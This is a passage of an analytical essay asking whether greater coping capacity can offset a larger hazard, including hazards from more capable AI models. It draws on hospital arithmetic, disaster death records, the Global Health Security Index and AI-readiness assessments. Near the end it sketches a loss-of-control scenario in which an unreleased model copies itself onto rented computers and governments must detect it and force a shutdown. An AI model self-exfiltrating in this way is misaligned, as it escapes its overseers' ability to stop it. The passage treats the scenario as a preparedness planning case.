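| 20 | 74 | 2.5% | 0.5 |

To keep the expected shortfall where it was, the hospital needs enough beds to satisfy 20 × exp(−*c*/20) = 10 × exp(−3), which gives *c* = 20 × (3 + ln 2), or about 74. So when the hazard doubles, capacity has to rise by nearly 150 per cent. If the hazard rises tenfold, the hospital needs about 530 beds, almost 18 times as many as it started with. Even with the added beds, failures are worse when they happen. If the average number of patients doubles from 10 to 20, the average shortfall when the hospital runs out of beds also doubles from 10 to 20, however many beds it has.

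The doubled shortfall does not depend on the exponential distribution. If an accident sends 40 patients to a hospital with 30 beds, 10 people go without a bed. If both figures double, 20 people go without. The shortfall doubles in this way for every accident large enough to fill the beds, so the average shortfall doubles too.

The number of extra beds needed depends on the distribution, and the exponential one requires fairly few because it makes very large accidents extremely rare. Suppose instead that an accident with twice as many patients is still a quarter as likely, however large the numbers get. If the average number of patients doubled, the hospital would then need four times as many beds, or 120, to keep the expected shortfall the same.

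*Risk awareness and assessment* treats the probability of harm and the expected loss as interchangeable, but they give different results in the hospital example. Doubling both hazard and capacity leaves the chance of the hospital being overwhelmed unchanged, but doubles the number of people who go without care. Dividing hazard by capacity therefore gives the right answer if risk means the probability of harm, but not if it means the expected loss.

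Subtraction does even worse here. Average patients minus beds is 10 − 30 = −20 at the start and 20 − 60 = −40 after both double, so risk appears to fall even though the expected shortfall has doubled. Subtracting capacity was the stricter method for the town with a hazard of 4, but it is the more permissive one when capacity exceeds average demand. This is because averaging obscures the rare large accidents, which are the only ones that overwhelm the hospital.

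The same reasoning applies to cyberattacks. Suppose a new AI model doubles the number of organisations that a typical wave of attacks disables, and a country doubles its incident teams in response. The waves would overwhelm the teams no more often than before, but each time they did, twice as many organisations would be left waiting for help. The calculation also favours the offset claim, because it assumes that anyone who gets a bed comes to no harm, every bed stays usable, and help arrives in time.

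### Objections and replies

Hazard, vulnerability and capacity have no common scale, so assessors have to invent one, and their choices affect how much hazard an improvement seems to offset. For example, INFORM uses health spending per person as one of its many indicators of capacity, with $50 as the worst value and $3,000 as the best. If a country raises its spending from $1,500 to $2,250, it covers half the remaining distance to the best value, so its score for lack of capacity on this indicator falls by half. With a best value of $6,000, the same increase would lower the score by only a sixth. Either ceiling is defensible for ranking countries, but a country that used the score to decide how much hazard to accept would get very different answers from the two.

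An assessor may also count capacity twice. Wisner and colleagues define vulnerability as the characteristics that influence people's "capacity to anticipate, cope with, resist and recover from" a natural hazard. On that definition, the vulnerability term in the original H × V already includes capacity. Suppose a clinic starts keeping offline copies of its records, and this halves the harm an attack would do. An assessor who halves the clinic's vulnerability and also doubles its capacity will conclude that its risk has fallen by three-quarters rather than by half.

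Assessors could avoid this by defining the two terms separately, but dividing one by the other would still be questionable, because vulnerability and capacity are not opposite ends of one spectrum. Vulnerability often comes from how a society shares out land, money and power, which the people at risk can do little about. Their capacities include their own knowledge, skills and contacts. Very vulnerable people can have far more of these capacities than people who are much less vulnerable.

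For example, a family in a riverside slum may have no savings and no right to the land but know the escape routes and have relatives who would take them in. A wealthy couple nearby may have good insurance and a solid house but not know what to do in a flood. If an assessor gives the family a vulnerability of 8 and a capacity of 4, and the couple a vulnerability of 2 and a capacity of 1, the ratio is 2 for both. The formula would then give them the same risk from the same flood, even though the family needs secure housing and the couple mainly needs advice.

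In practice, the two measures may also be hard to tell apart. Lagüera González and Smallenbroek found a correlation of 0.77 between INFORM's scores for vulnerability and for lack of coping capacity, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. This is partly because poor countries tend to score badly on both, as one would expect. But it means the index provides fairly little evidence about countries where one score is high and the other low.

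A different problem arises when the hazard is a person. Methods for protecting American infrastructure against terrorists multiplied threat, vulnerability and consequence, which required a probability of attack for each target. In 2008, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox pointed out that attackers choose their targets partly by looking at the defences, so this probability changes when the defences do. He argued that analysts should model how attackers adapt.

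Suppose an attacker is equally likely to strike either of two hospitals, and 80 per cent of attacks on each succeed. One hospital then improves its defences so that only 20 per cent of attacks on it succeed. If the attacker still chooses at random, the overall success rate falls to 50 per cent. An attacker who can see the difference will choose the other hospital and still succeed 80 per cent of the time. Real attackers often know less than this, so the true rate may lie somewhere in between. Improving both hospitals would help in either case. But a developer could not enter one hospital's improvement into the formula and conclude that it justifies a model that makes attacks easier.

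Defenders of the formulas can reply that hardly anyone designed them for this purpose. Wisner and colleagues call theirs a pseudo-equation, and it works well as an aid to memory. *Risk, Hazard and Vulnerability*, a teaching page, presents it as a table that rates each factor low or high. A mobile home is at high risk in Oklahoma City, where tornadoes are common, and at low risk in Spokane, where they are rare. A reinforced steel building in Oklahoma City is also at low risk, but nobody would conclude that the people in it could safely accept any number of extra tornadoes.

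INFORM has a similarly limited aim. Marin-Ferrer and colleagues warn that politicians can draw simplistic conclusions from a composite index, and that it cannot account for interactions between its dimensions, such as disaster planning that also reduces exposure. The 2017 version left out technological hazards because, they explain, a list of a country's nuclear and chemical plants was not enough without data on the area that an accident at each could affect.

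This is a good reply, and it explains why the question of offsetting rarely came up. A government can't decide whether an earthquake happens, but it can decide whether to allow a chemical plant. WADEM's *Health Disaster Management* (2016) separates hazards "dictated by nature" from those that human activities produce. Its example is a company that builds a hazardous plant in a country with looser regulations. The country gains jobs and taxes, and some may call this "development", even if local people do not know what safety measures the plant needs. Those people have taken on a new hazard and a substantial risk. For hazards like this, a formula that ranks places by need leaves out the main question of whether to accept the hazard.

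But some organisations use the formulas as more than memory aids or ranking tools. Coventry University presents its version as a way "to estimate the possible losses". UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, has adapted INFORM partly so that it can set lighter preparedness standards for low-risk countries. This is still quite different from the offset claim, because UNICEF is deciding how much to prepare and has no control over the hazard. It does show how a low overall score can become a reason to relax a safeguard, even when the score is low only because strengths in one area have offset a serious hazard in another.

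### The capability–control gap

Recent work on AI has produced another version of the comparison. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define a "capability–control gap" as

**G = C<sub>AI</sub> − C<sub>control</sub>**

The first term represents AI capabilities that have serious consequences. The second represents the combined ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt AI systems. The second term covers only prevention, and Sienicki and Sienicki treat recovery separately. If capability grows faster than control, the gap between them widens.

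Like the subtraction in the Coventry course, this calculation needs both terms in the same units. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that neither quantity "has an agreed scalar measure", and they call the gap "conceptual shorthand" unless an assessor first defines both on a common scale. They also reject a universal formula that multiplies capability, autonomy, access and other factors, because different factors matter in different routes to disaster. For example, a criminal can do severe harm with a system that has little autonomy.

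Sienicki and Sienicki also do not treat a stable gap between capability and control as a sign of safety. A stable gap may already be unsafe, even though a widening one may still leave an adequate margin. Matching growth in capability with equal growth in control would therefore not be enough to justify a more capable system. They would instead examine what people allow AI systems to do, what could happen as a result, and whether anyone could recognise a dangerous process and stop it in time.

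## How far has coping capacity reduced deaths and losses?

A formula that divides by capacity implies that more capacity means less harm, and disaster records largely support this. Wealthy and well-governed countries lose far fewer people than others to similar storms, and people in the path of a typical storm or flood are much less likely to die than they were in the 1980s. It is less clear how much of these differences comes from coping capacity rather than from sturdier houses, embankments and higher incomes.

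### Comparing countries

In an influential early study, *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (2005), the economist Matthew Kahn compared annual disaster deaths in 73 countries from 1980 to 2002. Rich countries had as many disasters as poor ones but far fewer deaths. He estimated that a country of 100 million people with an average income of $2,000 would lose about 940 people a year to natural disasters, but only about 180 if average income were $14,000. Democracies and countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths, but only in calculations that left income out. Kahn had no measure of how many people each disaster reached, so a country might have had few deaths because it coped well or because its worst storms missed the cities.

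In a 2020 study, Elizabeth Tennant and Elisabeth Gilmore compared deaths from tropical cyclones in 67 countries with a World Bank score for government effectiveness, which summarises how people rate a country's public services, civil service and policymaking. They estimated how many people had faced winds of a given strength by reconstructing the winds along each storm's track and laying them over population maps. They also included rainfall. The study is one of the few on governance that the review *Hurricanes and Health Equity* found.

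In storms of similar strength and reach, countries that scored one standard deviation higher on government effectiveness had about half as many deaths, even after allowing for income. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between an average country and one in the top sixth. When the analysis also included infant mortality and schooling, income no longer had a statistically significant effect, but government effectiveness did. This is good evidence that institutions matter in their own right.

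But the score covers government in general. An effective government enforces building codes and maintains sea walls as well as running evacuations, and the analysis cannot separate the effects of each. The analysis also relies on differences between countries. Government scores changed little within most countries over the period, and the effect was no longer significant after controlling for each country's other fixed characteristics.

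Gaps in the data are unlikely to explain why well-governed countries look safer. Most of these studies take their death counts from EM-DAT, an international database of disasters, so a storm that did little harm may not appear in it. In a check of 1,157 occasions when storm winds reached inhabited land, the database was less likely to include those in richer and better-governed countries. The missing storms probably include some in which coping capacity kept the harm low, so their absence makes the main result more credible.

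In *Understanding human vulnerability to climate change*, Birkmann, Jamshed and colleagues (2022) reported a larger difference. They combined INFORM's vulnerability and capacity scores with those from a similar index, the WorldRiskIndex, and sorted countries into five groups. Between 2010 and 2019, the average flood, drought or storm killed 15 times as many people in the most vulnerable group as in the least vulnerable. The true gap may be wider, because poor countries often fail to record deaths.

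The ratio of 15 is still a poor guide to what coping capacity achieves. It does not account for the strength of each event or the number of people exposed. It also depends heavily on the index used. The WorldRiskIndex alone gives a ratio of 6 and INFORM alone gives 24, partly because INFORM's most vulnerable group includes countries such as Somalia. The scores also combine measures of hospitals and government with measures of hunger, poverty and inequality.

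Grouping the countries also hides a lot of variation. Across individual countries, the correlation between the combined score and deaths per event was only 0.285, so the score accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in deaths. Because Birkmann and colleagues used scores from 2019, at the end of the decade they studied, their comparison does not test whether the score could have predicted the deaths.

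### Changes over time

*Empirical evidence of declining global vulnerability to climate-related hazards* (Formetta and Feyen, 2019) examined 16,412 weather disasters that the reinsurance company Munich Re recorded between 1980 and 2016. Formetta and Feyen drew a circle around each disaster's centre and estimated the population and economic output inside it. They then divided deaths by the exposed population, and economic losses by the exposed output.

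Between the 1980s and 2007–2016, the death rate fell to less than a sixth of what it had been, and the loss rate fell to about a fifth. Both rates declined whether the circles had a radius of 50 or 400 kilometres. Poorer countries improved faster, but their death rate was still 4.4 times that of richer countries at the end of the period. Deltares' *New evidence* describes a similar decline in the share of exposed people killed by storm surges, the rises in sea level that storms cause.

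These are large improvements, but they describe the typical disaster. For each hazard and year, Formetta and Feyen used the median death rate across events, so a storm that kills 100,000 people affects the result no more than any other event above the median. Total deaths showed no significant trend over the period, and total damage grew by about $2.6 billion a year. Much of the difference between the falling rates and these totals comes from growth in population and property in hazardous places. Better reporting may also have lowered the median by adding more small events to the database.

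Large death tolls are harder to overlook, and they too have become less common. According to *The Human Impact of Tropical Cyclones*, the number of cyclones that killed at least 100 people fell from 64 in the 1980s to 35 in the 2000s, even though the total number of cyclones in the data rose from 301 to 459.

### Three cyclones in Bangladesh

Bangladesh is probably the best-known case of a poor country that sharply reduced its disaster deaths. The 1970 Bhola cyclone, which struck what was then East Pakistan, was among the deadliest disasters in history. Cyclones with almost the same peak wind speeds struck in 1991 and 2007, according to Bangladesh's meteorological department.

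| Cyclone | Peak wind | Highest storm surge | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhola, 1970 | 224 km/h | about 10 metres | 250,000–500,000 |
| Gorky, 1991 | 225 km/h | about 7 metres | about 139,000 |
| Sidr, 2007 | 223 km/h | about 6 metres | 3,400–4,200 |

In the early 1970s, Bangladesh's government and the Red Cross movement set up a programme that trained volunteers to pass on storm warnings and help people reach safety. The volunteers, who numbered more than 40,000 by 2007, received warnings by radio and spread them through the villages with megaphones and sirens. The country also built raised concrete shelters, many of which serve as schools in normal times. The number of shelters grew from a few hundred in 1991 to well over 2,000 by 2007. About three million people left their homes before Cyclone Sidr arrived that year.

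*Risk factors for mortality in the Bangladesh cyclone of 1991* (Bern and colleagues, 1993) reports a survey covering 1,123 people from 45 groups of houses. About 22 per cent of those who did not reach a brick or concrete building died, while everyone who took refuge in one survived. The survey was not a random sample, and people who lived near a solid building may have been better off in other ways. But most cyclone deaths in Bangladesh are from drowning, so it makes sense that a strong building above the water would save lives.

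Cyclone Sidr killed about 97 per cent fewer people in 2007 than the 1991 cyclone did, and higher incomes can explain only part of that fall. Average income in Bangladesh rose by roughly 60 per cent between the two storms. In Tennant and Gilmore's cyclone data, an income difference of that size is associated with about 40 per cent fewer deaths, even counting the effect of the better government that often accompanies higher incomes.

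But warnings and shelters account for only part of the remaining improvement. *Reduced death rates from cyclones in Bangladesh* (Haque and colleagues, 2012) also credits coastal embankments and tree planting, which reduce the force or height of the water before it reaches people. In *Why relatively fewer people died?* (2009), the geographer Bimal Paul compared Sidr with the 1991 cyclone, which had similar winds, and found that Sidr's lower death toll was also partly due to the duration of the storm and its surge, and to when and where it came ashore. Sidr struck further west, where the Sundarbans mangrove forest shielded part of the coast.

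Response probably accounts for a large share of the fall, because it moved millions of people out of the water's reach, but three storms are too few to estimate the percentage. A comparison with Myanmar also suggests that response matters. Cyclone Nargis killed about 140,000 people there in 2008, six months after Sidr. PRIO's *Peace and good institutions save lives from floods* blames the government for obstructing international aid and excluding poor people and ethnic minorities from relief. It credits capable institutions in Bangladesh with evacuating millions before Cyclone Amphan in 2020. The comparison is imperfect, because storms as strong as Nargis rarely reach the part of Myanmar that it hit, and people there had little experience of them.

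### What death tolls leave out

Evacuation saves people but not most of their property. Sidr still did about $1.7 billion of damage in Bangladesh, mostly to houses, crops and infrastructure. In the countries that Birkmann and colleagues studied, economic losses followed the opposite pattern to deaths, with the average event doing 16 times as much damage in the least vulnerable countries as in the most vulnerable. This is mainly because richer countries have more expensive things to lose. A flood that ruins a light-rail system costs far more than one that washes away a dirt road, even if both leave people unable to travel.

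Measuring losses as a share of exposed output, as Formetta and Feyen do, allows for this difference and gives a more favourable picture. A falling loss rate is evidence that societies have become better at protecting what they own. Anyone deciding whether to accept a new hazard also needs to know the total loss, which can rise while the rate falls.

Official death counts can also miss most of the people who die. *Mortality caused by tropical cyclones in the United States* examined how 501 storms affected death rates between 1930 and 2015. Government statistics record an average of 24 immediate deaths per storm, but death rates stayed higher than expected for 15 years afterwards, adding 7,000 to 11,000 deaths per storm on average. These are statistical estimates, and it is difficult to connect any one death to a storm ten years earlier. If they are roughly right, the United States is much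 better at preventing drownings than at helping people recover, and studies that count only immediate deaths overstate how well wealthy countries cope.

Deaths are also concentrated in a few extreme events. Tropical cyclones killed more than 423,000 people between 1979 and 2016, over half of them in two storms, the 1991 cyclone in Bangladesh and Nargis. Tennant and Gilmore excluded Indian Ocean cyclones, partly because the records of their tracks were incomplete, so their finding on government effectiveness is based on neither storm.

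A single disaster can also change a global trend. Our World in Data's *The world has become more resilient to disasters but investment is needed* cites a World Meteorological Organization finding that deaths from weather disasters fell almost threefold between 1970 and 2019. The Bhola cyclone struck in the first year of that period. Formetta and Feyen start in 1980 and count about 815,000 deaths over the next 37 years. Bhola alone killed between a third and three-fifths as many people as all the disasters in their data. This is one reason deaths can fall steeply in one dataset and show no clear trend in another.

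### When the next disaster is bigger

Little of this evidence concerns what happens when the hazard grows along with capacity, as it would under the offset claim. Kreibich, Van Loon and colleagues (2022) come closer to testing that in *The challenge of unprecedented floods and droughts in risk management*. They collected 45 pairs of events, 26 of floods and 19 of droughts. The two events in each pair struck the same area, on average 16 years apart. For each pair, they judged whether the hazard, exposure, vulnerability and resulting harm had risen or fallen, and whether the change was large or small.

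Comparing two events in the same place removes many of the differences that complicate comparisons between countries, and it shows how people respond to a disaster. Vulnerability fell between the two events in 80 per cent of the pairs, and flood and drought management improved in 71 per cent. The table groups the results by how the second event compared with the first.

| Second event | Pairs | Less harm | Similar harm | More harm |
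|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker or about as strong | 27 | 18 | 7 | 2 |
| Somewhat stronger | 11 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Much stronger | 7 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

When the second event was no stronger than the first, it usually did less harm. In eight pairs, the second hazard was about as strong as the first but did less harm, and vulnerability had fallen in all eight. In Peru's Piura region, for example, a flood killed 366 people in 1998. The authorities then improved forecasts and founded new emergency agencies, and charities organised evacuation exercises. A slightly weaker flood in 2017 killed 159 people, even though the population had grown.

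The results for somewhat stronger events give the offset claim some support. In six of the 11 pairs, the second event did no more harm than the first, and in two it did less. One of these two pairs was the 2002 and 2013 floods on the Danube in Germany and Austria. Peak flow was about 30 per cent higher in 2013, but damage fell from €4 billion to €2.3 billion. Between the floods, the two countries spent about €3.6 billion on better defences, warnings and emergency services, and introduced new building codes.

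The other success was in Barcelona, where flood damage fell from €33.6 million in 1995 to €3.5 million in 2018. More rain fell in the second storm, but over 21 hours instead of four, which would have given the drains more time to clear it. The Danube is therefore the stronger example. Even there, much of the spending was on prevention, so the result is not evidence that response alone can offset a larger hazard.

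But when the second event was much stronger than the first, it usually did more harm. This happened in six of seven such cases, and in none did the second event do less. Kreibich and colleagues call these second events "unprecedented" because local people had probably not experienced anything like them. In Malmö, Sweden, a rainstorm of a size expected about once in 24 years did €6 million of damage. A few years later, one expected about once in 135 years overwhelmed the sewers, flooded basements and did €66 million of damage. After a two-year drought in 2003–2004, Cape Town added a dam to its water supply and planned how to restrict water use. The next severe drought lasted four years and nearly exhausted its reserves.

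Part of the explanation for these failures is that sewers, levees and reservoirs may give little protection beyond their design limits, much like the hospital with a fixed number of spare beds. Authorities also tend to prepare for another disaster like the last one, because they tend to improve their defences after a disaster and people judge the likelihood of extreme events largely by those they remember.

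In most of these cases, the improvements did not offset the larger hazard, because harm rose anyway. They may still have helped, since without the new dam Cape Town might have run out of water sooner.

Seven events is a small number, and Kreibich and colleagues acknowledge that calling them unprecedented is subjective, since it depends on a comparison with one earlier event. The researchers also knew how each event had turned out when they scored the changes. Lower vulnerability was associated with less harm from floods, but the relationship was not significant for droughts.

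Research on cyclones is consistent with the idea that communities learn to cope with hazards they have already faced. Monash University's *We studied 217 tropical cyclones globally to see how people died* describes research on 1,356 communities in Australia, Brazil, the Philippines and six other places between 2000 and 2019. According to Scimex's *Tropical cyclones likely to lead to greater health impacts*, the risk of death was substantially higher in communities that had historically experienced fewer cyclones, and in more deprived ones. The study was observational, so it cannot prove that inexperience caused the deaths.

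The safest inference is that past disasters demonstrate capacity only for events of roughly the size and type a society has already handled. A somewhat larger event may also be manageable, especially after heavy investment, but success becomes much less certain as events get further from experience. The same limit applies to using a country's record to justify a more hazardous AI model. If its incident teams have contained several attacks that each disabled ten hospitals, that record is good evidence that they could contain another, and some evidence that they could manage an attack on 12. It is weak evidence that they could manage an attack on 200 hospitals, or one that uses methods they have never seen.

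## Can capacity be measured before it is needed?

A society facing a new kind of AI hazard has no record of coping with it. Anyone making the offset claim therefore has to estimate the society's capacity in advance, from evidence such as its hospitals, trained staff and emergency plans. The best test of such estimates so far comes from public health, where researchers scored almost every country's readiness for an epidemic just before COVID-19 emerged.

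### The Global Health Security Index and COVID-19

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security (GHS) Index in October 2019. They scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 in six categories: prevention, detection and reporting, rapid response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the wider risk environment. The overall score was a weighted average of the six. According to *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic*, the scores came from 140 questions, including some on whether a country tested its response plans in exercises.

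The average country scored only about 40. The United States came first with 83.5 and led in four of the six categories. The United Kingdom came second with 77.9 and had the highest score for rapid response.

*The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) compared these scores with how 36 wealthy countries had fared by 15 May 2020. It ranked each country on cases and deaths per million people, tests per thousand, and the share of patients who had recovered, then averaged the four ranks. The United States came 32nd and the United Kingdom 35th. New Zealand, which had tied for 35th place in the world on the index, came first. Overall, countries with better index rankings tended to do worse, with a moderate correlation of −0.41.

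This was an early and rather rough test. The recovery figures are especially unreliable. They put the recovery rate at 124 per cent in New Zealand and below half a per cent in the United Kingdom, which must reflect differences in how countries kept records. But the two top-scoring countries also did badly on deaths alone, where the United States ranked 29th and the United Kingdom 33rd. Australia, however, ranked fourth in the world on the index and had the fewest deaths per million.

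Two years later, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) published a much larger study, *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, covering 177 countries up to September 2021. They looked separately at how many people caught the virus and what share of those infected died, because a country might be good at preventing infection and bad at treatment, or the reverse. They used estimates that corrected for unreported deaths, and adjusted for national income and other conditions that governments could not quickly change. These included altitude and season for infections, and age for deaths among the infected.

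None of the 12 measures of pandemic preparedness, which included the GHS Index and its components, had a meaningful association with either outcome. Health spending, hospital beds and other measures of health care did no better. But countries where more people trusted the government, or trusted one another, had fewer infections. If the association is causal, raising trust between people everywhere to at least the level in Denmark might have prevented 40 per cent of the world's infections, and doing the same for trust in government might have prevented 13 per cent.

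It is uncertain whether trust itself makes the difference, because countries with little trust between people also tend to have more corruption and inequality, and any of these could affect how an epidemic spreads. Still, trust could plausibly matter, since most of what slowed the virus before vaccines depended on people changing their behaviour. An assessor who counts a government's laboratories and plans learns little about whether people will do so.

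### Correcting the death counts

Defenders of the index reasonably reply that the early studies compared death counts that were not comparable. A country with good laboratories and thorough death records finds more of its COVID-19 deaths, so it looks worse than a country that misses them. High-scoring countries also tend to have older populations, and older people are more likely to die if infected. In Bollyky and colleagues' data, age accounted for about 47 per cent of the variation between countries in the share of infected people who died.

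*Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number normally expected, adjusted for under-reporting and age. According to the GHS Index website, the study found that the vast majority of countries that began the pandemic with strong capacity had lower death rates than less prepared ones. The researchers had an interest in the result, since they included staff of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped create the index, but their criticism of the earlier death counts is still sound.

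A later study shows how much the corrections matter. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) compares death rates 300 days after each country's first case, holding income constant. The table gives the difference in deaths associated with each extra 10 per cent on the index.

| Death rate used | Difference in deaths | Range of uncertainty |
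|---|---|---|
| As reported | 3% higher | 7% lower to 14% higher |
| Corrected for missing deaths | 7% lower | 17% lower to 4% higher |
| Corrected for missing deaths and age | 10% lower | 20% lower to no difference |

The corrections change the direction of the association, but the final estimate is only just distinguishable from zero. The association was stronger 100 days after the first case, at 16 per cent.

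The result also depends on when deaths are compared. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, looked at the larger EU countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores had more deaths per person. By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 countries with higher scores had fewer deaths per person, with a correlation of −0.55. The virus reached some well-prepared countries early, so a comparison in May 2020 partly measured which countries the virus had reached first.

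These corrections do not fully explain the results of Bollyky and colleagues, who had already allowed for unreported deaths and age. Part of the remaining disagreement may arise because they examined infections separately from the risk of death once infected. An index might be weakly related to each but more clearly related to total deaths. They also used a strict threshold because they were checking 28 factors, counting an association as significant only if chance would produce one that strong less than 0.18 per cent of the time. An association as uncertain as the last one in the table would fail that test, even if it were real.

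The index probably does contain some information about how countries fared. PHCC, a New Zealand public health organisation, reports that the index also tracked outcomes for older diseases reasonably well. Before COVID-19, each 10-point rise in a country's score was associated with a 4.8 per cent fall in the proportion of deaths caused by communicable diseases. But a correlation across many countries is not enough to support the offset claim, because somebody has to decide how much hazard one particular country can accept.

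The scores are a poor basis for that. The United States scored about 43 points above the world average. If we take the last row of the table at face value, a country with that lead should have had around 40 per cent fewer deaths than an average country of similar income and age, but the range of uncertainty runs from no reduction to about 60 per cent. Even Goldschmidt's correlation for July 2021 leaves roughly 70 per cent of the variation in deaths unexplained. Researchers could make the corrections only once they had data on deaths, so nobody could have used them in late 2019 to check whether the American score was too high.

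The United Kingdom's experience suggests that a high score can mislead when a country has prepared for a somewhat different disease from the one it faces. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's national risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the country prepared seriously for one. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that these preparations did not anticipate a virus that people could spread without having symptoms.

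### When indices agree

Consulting several indices may not solve the problem, because indices can agree by measuring similar things, whether or not those things save lives. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (2020) compares the GHS Index with the Joint External Evaluation, the World Health Organization's voluntary assessment of countries' readiness, and reports a strong correlation of 0.82 between them. But both correlated only weakly with deaths up to July 2020, and in the wrong direction, since countries with higher scores had more reported deaths. The death counts are uncorrected, so they are weak evidence that either index is useless.

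Different disaster indices can also lead to quite different answers to the same question. Birkmann and colleagues compared deaths per disaster in the most and least vulnerable countries, and the gap was much wider with INFORM than with the WorldRiskIndex. The two indices group countries differently, partly because their makers chose different indicators and weights. A developer who wanted to argue that a country could handle more hazard could therefore pick the index that rated that country best.

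### Australia's readiness for AI attacks

Gandhi and colleagues ran into similar problems when they tried rating Australia's readiness with their framework. For biological attacks, they drew heavily on the 2021 edition of the GHS Index, because its makers publish the detailed scores behind each country's total. They found no cybersecurity index whose makers did the same.

The trial produced a long list of figures but no way to tell whether they were good enough, because Gandhi and colleagues had not defined an adequate level of resilience or collected results for other countries. Many of their sources were rankings, which only compare countries with one another, so a country can rank near the top and still lack a basic safeguard. Australia, for example, came second in the world for its oversight of research that could be misused, but it scored just 50 per cent and did not require companies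 to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

Some of the figures also support opposite conclusions. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, places Australia in the top tier of its cybersecurity index, but in 2024 only 15 per cent of Australian government bodies met the security practices required of them. Australia had a perfect score for real-time disease surveillance, but only two of six Queensland hospitals in one survey had trained for a chemical or biological attack in the previous year.

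Other figures stand in for things that are hard to count. Gandhi and colleagues estimated the supply of cybersecurity professionals from the 1.8 million Australian developers on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, but most programmers have never removed an intruder from a hospital's network. One entry for Australia's chemical and biological response plan is a grade of B− from the AI model Claude.

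Gandhi and colleagues acknowledged all this and did not attempt an overall score. They concluded that Australia could improve in several areas, including medical stockpiles, DNA screening and the government's own cybersecurity. These findings can help a government decide where to spend money, but they don't help a developer decide whether Australia is ready for a more dangerous model.

### Few recorded failures

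Capacity might also be judged by how often AI systems have already gone wrong in a country. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) gives a reason to be careful about trusting a capable government with more hazardous systems just because it has few AI failures on record. The title refers to imperial Chinese officials who controlled which reports reached the emperor. Niu argues that AI systems that sort, summarise and draft documents could create a similar problem for modern governments.

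Niu tested part of this idea with data on ten wealthy democracies from 2016 to 2024. Niu measured failures by whether the AI Incident Database, which relies on news reports and other public sources, recorded any incident in a country in a given year, and measured state capacity mainly by a UN score for online government services. Niu compared each country with itself over time, so lasting differences in law or culture should not affect the result.

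When a country's online services score rose by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, its chance of a recorded AI incident the next year was about 10 percentage points lower. This estimate used 80 observations and was not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. A second method gave a significant result, but it could use only 48 observations from six countries, because the other four had incidents either in every year or in none. The score had no clear relationship with the number of incidents per person.

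The main result could mean that governments with better digital services prevent more failures, or fix them before anybody is hurt. It could also mean that these governments are better at handling complaints internally, so fewer failures reach the newspapers. Niu favours the second explanation but accepts that the data cannot rule out the first, because a government that solves its problems and one that hides them can both have a clean public record.

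Niu supports the second reading with two scandals in highly digitised countries. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients and left them to prove the notices wrong. In the Netherlands, the authorities wrongly pursued families over childcare benefits. In both cases, harm built up for a long time before it became a national controversy. These cases show that a record with few reported problems can hide serious harm, but not that it usually does. Niu's statistics cover few countries and rely on uncertain estimates, so they are best treated as a reason to investigate further.

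The COVID-19 data had the opposite bias from the one in Niu's second reading, in which more capable governments look safer than they are. Better-prepared countries counted more of their dead, so they looked less safe than they were. In both cases, a government's capacity affects the records an assessor would use to judge it, so raw counts of past failures are a poor measure of capacity unless someone independent has checked how complete they are.

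### Plans, exercises and results

Several organisations now assess governments' readiness for AI directly. A recent example is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026 by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Its assessors searched public documents from 24 countries for answers to 130 yes-or-no questions. They used the answers to place each country in one of five tiers on each of 22 indicators.

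Many of the questions concern rules and institutions, such as a national AI strategy, a regulator with legal powers, and a law that requires companies to report incidents. Adopting a rule did not count as proof that anyone had applied it. For questions about implementation, assessors required a record of an event since the start of 2024, such as a penalty, an emergency exercise, or the response to a real incident.

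This is better than counting laws, but it still does not measure performance. To reach the second-highest tier for incident response, a country needs an emergency plan that covers AI and a record of one exercise or real response. It also needs a coordination arrangement between agencies, a review after an incident, or a record of system recovery. An exercise in which half the agencies failed to respond would count as much as a perfect one. The criteria for reviews and recovery come closer to measuring results, but they too require only that a record exists.

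Even by this standard, countries do poorly on response. About 40 per cent of the countries reached one of the top two tiers for incident response, around a quarter for reporting incidents and near misses, and about a fifth for controlling how companies deploy risky systems. Some countries may have arrangements that they do not publish, particularly where security is involved, and the World Internet Conference warns that a "no" means only that assessors found no evidence. It also declined to combine the results into an overall score for each country.

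### When one gap is enough

That restraint is sensible, because an overall score assumes that strength in one area can make up for weakness in another, and in some emergencies it can't. Mengesha and colleagues tried to find out which capabilities governments would need in different AI crises, and which of them have no substitute.

They listed 65 capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing an AI system after deployment. They also assembled a library of crises in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. In one example, an unreleased model copies itself onto rented computers. Somebody would have to detect this, and an agency would have to take charge and have the legal power to make the company renting out the computers shut the model down. For each capability, raters judged whether a crisis would call for it, whether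 a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it.

The pilot covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of those 13 were indispensable, so a government that lacked any one of them would fail. Far fewer were indispensable for biological attacks. Existing institutions also seemed better able to improvise a response to biological attacks and cyberattacks than to a loss of control.

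Suppose a loss-of-control crisis requires 12 capabilities, and the score for each is the chance that it works when needed. Country A scores perfectly on 11 of them but has no legal power to shut down rented computers. Country B scores fairly well on all 12.

| | Average score | Lowest score | Chance that all 12 work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| Country B | 90% | 90% | 28% |

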